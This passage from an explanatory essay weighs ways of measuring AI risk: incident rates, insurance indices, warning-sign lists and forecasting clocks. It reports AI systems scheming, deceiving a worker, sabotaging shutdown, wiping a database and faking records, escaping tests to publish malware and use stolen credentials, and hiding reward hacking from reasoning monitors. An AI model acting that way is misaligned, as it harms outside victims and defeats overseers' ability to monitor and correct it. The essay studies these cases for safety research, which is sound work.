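Crimes are harder to classify because criminals don't report their failed attempts. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues think AI-generated video and voices played a part in many of them. The rise would mean that each attempt had become more dangerous if scammers made only slightly more attempts, but that people had become harder to fool if attempts tripled. Mengesha and colleagues call the trajectory unclassifiable because nobody knows the number of attempts.

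They also abstain on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. The telecom company Verizon, which publishes a yearly collection of data breaches, recorded 117 at large financial organizations in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organizations that supply Verizon with data change from year to year, and it often doesn't know how large the victim was. An analyst could use the first pair of numbers to argue that the danger had more than halved, or the second to argue that it had grown by 40%. Abstaining is more honest, and it shows governments which data they would need to collect.

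### An insurer's index

Insurers also want to separate danger from use, since a customer that uses AI ten times as much may need to pay a higher premium even if the technology has become safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an incident index and a usage index for the most advanced AI systems. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as banned accounts and reported content. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the two years.

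The direction of the ratio doesn't depend on any single source. Trout and colleagues recalculated it with one or two inputs left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. But the size of the fall varies. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. The OpenAI comparison covers a single year, but it is the only one in which both numbers come from the same company.

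Trout and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of their data. They have only three yearly data points, and their incident index mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped. A company that invests more in detection will find more violations, which makes incidents seem to grow faster than they do. Journalists may also lose interest in AI failures as these become routine, so the ratio could fall without any improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that, in the AI Incident Database, this growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater attention to AI. The usage index has problems too. For example, newer models process far more text per answer because they reason at length, and the index counts the extra text as more use.

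The company behind the analysis, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and so benefits if AI looks insurable. Still, its finding agrees with the results for cars and chatbots, which are based on mostly different data.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

Trout and colleagues stress that the falling ratio doesn't show the level of risk or how losses are distributed, and they think the worst losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and several families had brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. A few lawsuits don't prove a trend, but growth in the worst losses could easily outweigh a falling rate. If incidents fall from 1,000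 at $1,000 each to 500, one of which costs $10 million, the total loss rises at least tenfold even though the number of incidents has halved.

If a catastrophe has never happened, its count of zero is very weak evidence of how likely it is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 26% in each of the past ten years, there would still be a 5% chance of having seen none. The count would also most likely stay at zero while the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 1%, so we can't use it to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

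Counts of smaller incidents can help track the risk of a catastrophe if those incidents share causes with it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that less severe incidents may precede every serious one, and nuclear regulators study minor failures for this reason. But many entries in AI incident databases concern problems such as deepfake fraud, which have little to do with whether an AI system could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

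Even when the causes are shared, harm per use is the wrong measure for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. In the insurance index, use grew about 19-fold while incidents per use fell by 80%, so incidents rose almost fourfold. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had started low and changed in the same proportion, it would be nearly four times as high as in 2023, even though each use of AI would be much safer.

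Incident rates can also miss the risk of failures that affect many users at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one of these models could go unnoticed for years, adding nothing to the incident rate, and then affect most of that company's customers in the same week.

For loss of control, a more relevant rate would be the number of cases like that of the coding agent that wiped a live database during a freeze on changes, divided by the number of tasks agents carry out. Companies could calculate this from their own logs, but outsiders usually can't, because the number of tasks is rarely public. Outsiders can list such cases and judge how serious each one is, but without the number of tasks they can't tell whether agents are disobeying in a larger share of tasks or just doing more of them.

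## Can a list of warning signs show whether loss of control is getting closer?

Even if people can't calculate how often AI agents disobey, they can list worrying developments in advance and watch for them. Two published lists do this for advanced AI, one covering abilities that might lead to a breakthrough and the other covering behavior that might come before a loss of control. Such lists are good for recording when something first happens, but much worse for showing whether it has since become more or less common. A sign can also disappear from view while the behavior behind it continues.

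### Choosing which milestones to watch

Coal miners once took canaries underground to warn them of bad air. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) call AI research milestones "canaries" if they would give early warning of a larger change. Researchers can easily think of hundreds of milestones, so the paper proposes a way to find the few that matter most.

The organizers first choose an event they want warning of, then ask experts what currently prevents it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because their expertise doesn't cover that question. They suggest asking these researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each of these limitations would then count as a milestone.

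Next, the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. The experts discuss the arrows and vote if they can't agree. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones that have many arrows leading out or that are bottlenecks on the way to an important later milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They used interviews with 25 experts, which produced a list of 34 missing abilities, but drew the arrows themselves to illustrate the method. One of their three candidate canaries is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. In their graph, it depends on compact representations of information, and it helps with five other abilities:

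- reinterpreting old data
- learning from changing data
- learning continually
- planning when rewards come late
- drawing analogies

The other candidates are representations that a system can take apart and recombine, and the use of concepts for things it can't observe directly, such as a person's intentions.

AI has clearly acquired several of the 34 abilities since 2021. Current models write grammatical text, answer questions about long documents and pictures, and construct mathematical proofs well enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the other abilities, such as conscious perception, would be hard to confirm even if AI had them.

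The canaries are also hard to check, because the paper gives no test for them. An AI agent can save notes and look them up weeks later, but its weights usually stay fixed between training runs, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it has flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that recombinable representations underpin both grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI now has both abilities. It must have acquired these representations at some point, unless they were only helpful and it found another route. Either way, someone watching for this canary would have had no agreed moment for raising the alarm.

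A second example concerns election manipulation. Cremer and Whittlestone imagine campaign managers explaining that voters stop replying once they realize they are chatting with a bot, which would make the bots' poor language skills a bottleneck. Chatbots can now hold long, fluent conversations, so that bottleneck has largely gone. Elections have not necessarily become easier to swing, because persuading a voter takes more than fluent language, and the effect of automated campaigns was already in dispute in 2021.

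Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low bar for calling something a canary, or early warning sign, because they would rather accept some false alarms than miss an important change. They recognize two drawbacks. The method assumes a delay between the canary and the advances it warns of, but one breakthrough might lead to others too quickly for governments to prepare. AI developers could also use a good map of milestones to decide what to work on next.

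Even a perfect map would track only ability. An AI system could have all 34 abilities and still do what people tell it, so a list of warning signs for loss of control also needs to cover behavior.

### Seven kinds of behavior

The warning-sign list by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues covers seven kinds of behavior.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example from their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues hidden goals while appearing obedient | Models took fewer covert actions when they recognized a test |
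| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were easy to manipulate |
| Deception | Systematically gives people false beliefs | GPT-4 told a worker it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
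| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or other resources without permission | No case labeled as such |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | An agent that had always found coins at the right-hand end of a game ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becomes less safe over time | Researchers reported changes in ChatGPT's behavior |

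These cases differ greatly as evidence of danger. The coin game clearly showed that a system can learn the wrong goal, but nobody was at risk. The shutdown trials used a capable model but took place in an artificial setting. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common in later trials, though some models still sabotaged the shutdown. A laboratory case mainly shows that a behavior is possible and gives little idea of how often it occurs when millions of people use the model for ordinary work.

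Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in reality. However, they sort their evidence into eleven groups and don't label any group as unauthorized resource acquisition, which is one of the seven. A much clearer case of it came to light a few months after they published.

### What each warning level requires

The framework's levels, in condensed form, are as follows.

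| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or products |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across products or uses; two or more indicators in the same system; or behavior becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
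| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in products; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems actively undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail while harm occurs at scale, or a system successfully pursues its own goals with cascading effects |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but their evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1. That evidence includes incidents in products and several experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown or replacement.

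Choosing among the next three levels is much harder. In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's live database and created fake records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3. The case also meets three of the criteria for Level 4, because it combines three indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable harm. Those criteria are separated by semicolons, with no "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them. If any one is enough, a single accident at one company put the world at Level 4, but if all are required, it did not, because such incidents weren't widespread.

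In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's three creators, says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the database case would stay below Level 4, because the company could recover its data even though the agent had told the user otherwise. Verma's test is simpler and clearer than the published criteria for Level 4, but it isn't one of them, so analysts who apply those criteria could assign a different level from those who apply her test.

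The levels also can't replace a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a 5% chance of the worst outcome only as a hypothetical, and their scale doesn't link any level to a chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept that the world is at Level 3, so a government would need other evidence to judge whether the chance is anywhere near 5%.

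### Tests that reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Most cases involved capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which testers hide a secret on a machine and ask the model to break in and find it.

OpenAI reported on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known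 breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

| Model and tester | How it reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, OpenAI | Exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Testers left a connection open by mistake | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Same mistake | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target |
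| Internal research model, Anthropic | Same mistake | Broke into a company's application, then stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Same mistake | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AI Security Institute | Testers gave it access on purpose | Took action against real people that went beyond its task |

The Mythos 5 case at Anthropic is the most detailed. The model found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had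 not blocked. One of the systems that installed the package belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

This is clearly unauthorized resource acquisition, the indicator that had lacked a labeled example. Its level is less clear because it depends on the meaning of "production", which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use for products in real use. If we classify the cases in the table by the purpose of the run, they are all controlled tests, which belong at Level 1 or, because several findings are of the same kind, at Level 2. If we classify them by where the harm happened, they are real incidents involving at least five organizations. That looks like the consistent pattern of Level 3, and the stolen credentials would count as measurable harm under Level 4. Anthropic applies "production" to the models themselves when it writes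 that its "production models" took harmful actions, although one was an internal research model and another an early version.

A badly sealed test might explain the other breakouts, but it can't explain the UK AI Security Institute's case, because the testers gave the agents internet access deliberately. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), they did this so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes this deliberate access from the misconfiguration in Anthropic's own tests.

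Counting a case by where the harm happened seems the better rule for this purpose. The security company had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and it would have suffered the same break-in if a paying customer had been running the model. But the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. If the level rises to 3 or 4 because of these tests, ordinary users may conclude that the products they use have become more dangerous. Separate entries for tests that affected outsiders and for products would avoid this.

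The words "isolated" and "widespread" are similarly hard to apply, because the framework doesn't account for how often a model had the opportunity to cause an incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and a later search of about 481 million records of model activity found no others as serious. That is about one in 69 million across all use, but in most of those records the model had no comparable opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

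The interpretation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (training a model to do what its developers intend). The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned. It had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

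The reassessment affects how many indicators apply. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, which is evidence against scheming. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which someone could take as a sign of deception. Relentlessly pursuing a practice task against real targets might also count as goal misgeneralization. One analyst could count one indicator in this case and another could count three, which is enough for Level 4 on the looser reading.

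The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. A chart of known incidents would have shown nothing in January and a cluster in late summer, mainly because that was when companies started looking. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release also failed to reveal misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

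### Could the warning level ever fall?

The framework has no rule for lowering a level. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any of the seven behaviors, even in research. If old cases keep counting after developers fix the problem, the world can never return to Level 0, or to Level 1 after a confirmed incident in a product. A scale that can only rise will eventually stop showing whether risk is rising or falling.

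Yet some of the behavior seems to be getting less common. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models. These are good signs, but they don't prove that the newer models would behave better outside a test. Those models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

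A repeated test is far more informative here than a handful of incidents. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models it had studied stopped after recognizing a real target. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three cases were too few to be sure. When it reran that model from different points in the incident, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

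The simplest way to let the level fall is to count only recent cases, such as those involving models in use during the past 12 months. The level would then drop as developers replaced badly behaved models with better ones. However, it would also drop if people stopped testing. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on July 23, and the UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk ones in August and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. Those pauses were sensible, but they would have reduced the number of new incidents without any change in the models. Anyone reporting a level based on recent cases would therefore also need to report how many tests were run.

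### When the sign fades and the behavior doesn't

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for warning signs, usually with the help of another AI model. The reasoning is useful for this, but training could remove the signs from it without changing the behavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an example, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Google examined a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run:

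- words associated with reward hacking had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the answers that suggest reward hacking had become 26% more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that this number grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did. At the start, the model would have mentioned 888 shortcuts and left 112 unmentioned. At the end, it would have taken 1,260, mentioning 801 and leaving 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

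The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The result comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. For a warning list, though, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If developers penalize the visible sign, they should expect to see less of it whether or not the behavior improves.

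The Mythos 5 incident shows another way a warning sign can fail. Anthropic later found that a new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed it because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. These monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behavior.

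A warning sign can appear before anyone has built a test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that skill did not exist. Analysts who dated the sign by its first measurement would have placed it too late.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A fall in observed warning signs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years ago, because people may be detecting a smaller share of the bad behavior. A rise is more convincing evidence of growing risk, provided people haven't also started looking harder.

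### Would anyone accept the alarm?

Even a clear sign is of little use if people don't agree that it is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they never will agree. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. The smoke was reported by 75% of the students who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

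The students could all see the smoke, but Yudkowsky explains that people look to others before reacting and are afraid of seeming foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expects plenty of warning signs from AI before it matches human intelligence, but he thinks people will be able to dispute each one, so none will work as an alarm.

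In her reply to Yudkowsky, *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Katja Grace doubts that fear of embarrassment explains as much as he thinks, or that alarms matter as much in real fires. People often ignore an alarm, and they often leave without one because they have talked to each other or seen enough for themselves. On this view, many things can prompt a group to act when it has been failing to, and people who worry about AI can work on these without waiting for a single decisive event.

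The breakouts of 2026 support part of each argument. They were highly visible, since several leading developers admitted within a few months that their models had attacked outsiders. But people drew different lessons from them, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the attack on his company proved what it had "long believed", that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses first. Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing models reliably as a reason to support a coordinated slowing of AI development.

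Less dramatic signs are even easier to dismiss. Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview that people often write off worrying behavior in products as "glitches".

On the other hand, organizations did react quickly. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and later signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute introduced tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring before it resumed its highest-risk tests. Neither had to wait for the whole field to agree on how close a loss of control was, which fits Grace's view. But these were changes to how AI is tested, and they were fairly easy to agree on. People still disagreed about whether the incidents also justified slowing AI development.

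## Can many signs be combined into one index or clock?

Signs of AI risk often move in opposite directions. Compared with the model before it, OpenAI's Astra is better at hacking, behaves better in tests and is harder to monitor. A minister may reasonably ask whether the overall risk has risen or fallen. An index gives a single answer, but someone first has to decide how much each sign counts, and that decision can determine whether the index rises or falls.

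### How an index adds up its parts

The builder of an index chooses measurements, converts them to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Suppose a government tracks the danger from AI agents with three measurements, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. It decides that 50 harmful incidents per million tasks should score 100, so 30 incidents score 60.

| Part | Year 1 | Year 2 | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 |
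|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a hacking test | 40% | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Harmful incidents per million tasks | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of developers without outside audits | 80% | 70% | 80 | 70 |
| **Index with equal weights** | | | **60** | **56.7** |
| **Index with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%** | | | **52** | **58** |

With equal weights, the index falls, and the government announces that the danger has fallen. A critic who thinks hacking matters most gives it 60% of the weight, and the index rises. Both use the same data, and their arithmetic is correct. If the other two parts share the remaining weight equally, the index rises whenever hacking gets more than about 43%.

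The choice of scale works like a hidden weight. If the government had set a score of 100 at 200 incidents per million tasks, the incident score would have fallen only from 15 to 10, and the index would have risen from 45 to 46.7, even with equal weights.

If no part of an index gets worse and at least one gets better, the index improves whatever positive weights are used. When some parts improve and others worsen, the direction depends on the weights, but the builder can at least publish the range of weights for which the index rises, so that readers can see whether their own weights fall within it.

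Adding the parts together also lets a gain in one hide a loss in another. In the example, the 20-point improvement in incidents cancels the 20-point rise in hacking ability. That might be fair if both measured the same kind of harm. But if most of the incidents involve deleted files and the hacking ability could be used to shut down a power grid, few people would accept that trade, and a reader who sees only the total won't know that one change offset the other.

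### Adding up forecasts

Metaculus builds its indexes from forecasts. Some questions, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, are too vague to settle as true or false. To put a number on them, Metaculus asks about smaller events that can be settled and combines the answers, so nobody has to define readiness precisely or estimate its probability.

Each question gets a weight from the index's author. The size of the weight expresses how informative the question is, and its sign shows whether a "yes" should push the index up or down. Metaculus describes the result as a weighted average, without spelling out how it converts probabilities to the scale from −100 to 100. The simplest formula that fits the description is

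index = 100 × sum of [weight × (2 × probability − 1)] ÷ sum of the weights, ignoring their signs

The expression in round brackets turns a 100% chance of "yes" into 1, a 0% chance into −1 and a 50% chance into 0. An invented index might have two questions. The first has a weight of 3 and asks whether a law will require outside audits of AI models, which forecasters put at 60%. The second has a weight of −1 and asks whether a leading developer will stop publishing its safety tests, which they put at 30%. The first contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second −1 × −0.4 = 0.4, so the index is 100 × 1.0 ÷ 4 = 25. If forecasters raise the chance of the law to 70%, the index rises to 40.

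An index of 25 is a forecast of where the index will stand once all the questions have been settled. It doesn't mean a 25% chance of being ready, or that the world is a quarter of the way there. The index rises when forecasters think things look better than they previously expected. It is well suited to showing direction because the forecasts already include the progress people expect, so a law that passes on schedule hardly moves it.

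Participants at the November 2024 workshop set the weights for the AGI readiness index by distributing ten points each. A public list of AI safety incidents tied for first place with legislation that would make companies follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent. Participants looked for questions that were as independent of each other as possible and whose answers they couldn't already guess.

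Whether the questions are independent affects how much confidence to place in the index, but not the index itself. Suppose there are eight equally weighted questions, each with a 50% chance of a "yes", so the index stands at 0. If the questions are independent, the final value will probably be within about 35 points of 0. If the same election would settle all eight in the same direction, the final value will be either 100 or −100.

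Changes to the list of questions can also look like changes in the world. Metaculus planned to expand the readiness index with a question about a global treaty for sharing AI's benefits. Suppose an index of eight equally weighted questions stands at 20, and its author adds a ninth with the same weight and a 10% chance of a "yes". The index drops to about 9, although no forecaster has changed their mind. A fair comparison between years requires the same questions and weights in both.

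The dispute over the probability of catastrophe persists, partly as a dispute over weights. Metaculus says it hopes people will disagree with its weights, and it lets authors set them by anything from a formal measure of each question's information value to pure intuition. The disagreement is at least specific now, because someone who thinks incident lists matter less than audits can say by how much and recalculate the index.

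### Departures from a trend

Foretell, a forecasting project started by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used a different common scale, based on surprise (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). The project began with scenarios for 2025, split each into trends that would come before it, and found measurable quantities for each trend. A computer projected each quantity forward from past data, and a crowd of forecasters made its own predictions. The trend departure is the gap between the two, divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

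Trade between the US and China in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection. Past figures had been steady, so the interval was only $71 billion wide, and the departure was 109 ÷ 71 = 1.5. For 2021, the crowd expected a larger gap of $142 billion below the projection, but the unusual 2019 result had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. Dividing by the interval puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale, and gives less weight to changes in quantities that always fluctuate.

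Trade was one of four signs of rising tension between the two countries. The others were fewer visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional skills (1.1), worse American opinions of China (0.5) and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The simple average of all four is 0.6, or 0.8 if trade gets half the weight and the incursions a tenth. None of the four pointed towards lower tension, so changing the weights couldn't reverse the direction.

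Page and colleagues decided against averaging again to get a single number for each scenario because a second round would magnify errors in the choice of signs and weights. To show how badly this could have gone, the table averages their published trends for each scenario, counting a trend as negative if it points away from the scenario. In the Virtually Integrated scenario, tensions ease, AI companies flourish and software engineers work remotely from anywhere. In Domestic & Securitized, tensions rise and a weaker AI industry relies on military money. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, tensions rise while the industry booms.

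| Scenario | Average of all its trends | Average without remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One extreme sign can dominate a simple average of many signs. Page and colleagues judged that the world was moving away from the Virtually Integrated scenario and that the other two scenarios were nearly tied. A simple average would have put Virtually Integrated far ahead because one quantity, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, had a departure of 5.2 in the first year of the pandemic.

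A trend departure also misses anything that worsens at its usual rate. If AI-enabled thefts have doubled every year and forecasters expect them to double again, the departure is zero, even though twice as many people will be robbed. The method can show a government that its assumptions are out of date, but an index of departures can stay flat while the risk grows.

CSET later checked the method on the 16 questions that had been settled. In 2020, for example, the projection for US–China trade was $635 billion, the crowd predicted $510 billion and the true figure was $560 billion. The crowd overestimated the departure but was closer than the projection. Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 on the departure scale, compared with about 0.56 for the projection. The crowd was clearly more accurate than the projection on eight questions, less accurate on three and roughly as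 accurate on five.

That is encouraging, but there were only 16 questions, and they covered periods of different lengths. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer, though CSET rechecked the most doubtful cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference. Some of the results also come from 2020, when the pandemic made projections from earlier trends unusually easy to beat.

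The crowd's largest errors matter more for an indicator of direction than its average error. It expected US Department of Defense spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above trend, but spending turned out below it. Rising military spending on AI was one of the two trends that had led Page and colleagues to favor their two leading scenarios. The crowd also expected funding for facial recognition companies, and media controversy about them, to continue as before, but both declined significantly.

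Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle whether an increase in a given sign is good or bad. In a follow-up on relations between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, CSET surveyed 17 experts and policymakers and compared their forecasts with those of a crowd of nearly 400. The optimists and pessimists differed most clearly on three quantities, including the revenue of large technology companies, and on those the crowd sided with the pessimists. But nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, while none of the pessimists did. An index would have had to give the sector's strength a positive or negative weight, and no forecast of that strength could show which was right.

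### Minutes to midnight

The Doomsday Clock, the most famous index of danger, has no formula. It dates from 1947, and midnight represents a global catastrophe caused by people. A board of experts chosen by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit media organization, sets the clock each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it had ever been, and the Bulletin's November 2026 issue still showed that time.

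The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives reasons ranging from nuclear arms and climate change to synthetic organisms. On AI, the board mentions its use by armed forces, disinformation, help with designing new pathogens, and the US government's withdrawal of an order on AI safety. The board thought all its main areas had got worse, so the direction of the 2026 move doesn't depend on how it weighted them. But in a year when nuclear tensions eased and AI became more dangerous, the Clock could move away from midnight, which would mislead someone interested only in AI.

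The meaning of a second on the Doomsday Clock is much less clear. The hand moved back seven minutes in 1991, when the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals, and forward four seconds in 2026. The first move was 105 times as large, but nobody claims that the danger changed 105 times as much. The board has had to take smaller steps as the hand nears midnight. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert interviewed for 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight*, worries that a clock so close to midnight loses its power.

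The Doomsday Clock's original setting of seven minutes to midnight was also arbitrary. It was chosen because it "suited the eye", according to The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight*. James Ball complained in the New Statesman (2023) that the Clock has never been more than 17 minutes from midnight, and compared it to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. His comparison is about right, since 17 minutes is 1.2% of a day.

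These objections concern the Clock's distance from midnight, but it may also rank years in the wrong order. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that it stood farther from midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in the much calmer year of 2007. The Bulletin responds that the Clock should follow lasting changes in the danger, not each crisis. That is reasonable for a clock that experts set once a year, but it means the Clock can miss the most dangerous weeks.

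IMD (2024), a Swiss business school, borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Clock, which it launched in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning very capable AI acting without human oversight, could do significant harm. A year later the school moved the clock to 20 minutes to midnight, its largest jump so far (IMD, 2025), and in March 2026 it moved the clock to 18 (IMD, 2026). The March reading is the latest, so it doesn't reflect the break-ins by AI models that came to light in the summer.

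The school's researchers track how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world and how it is regulated. They use expert opinions and a private dashboard that draws on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page gives no weights or formula, so outsiders can't recalculate the time or check whether the researchers counted this year's news the same way as last year's. Because the dashboard uses news feeds, growing coverage can also look like growing danger.

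IMD does not say what a minute on the Clock represents, so readers cannot tell whether a slower Clock means that risk is growing more slowly. The Clock moved nine minutes in its first year and two in the following six months, so its rate fell from nine minutes a year to four. But in explaining the March move, IMD described a "relentless" pace of new models, the spread of AI agents into ordinary business and a dangerous new phase in military AI.

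Both organizations reply that their clocks are for communicating. In answers republished by Middle East Transparent, the Bulletin says its Clock isn't a forecasting tool, and compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis from lab tests and X-rays. IMD says it uses its numbers to highlight trends and start discussions, and doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI.

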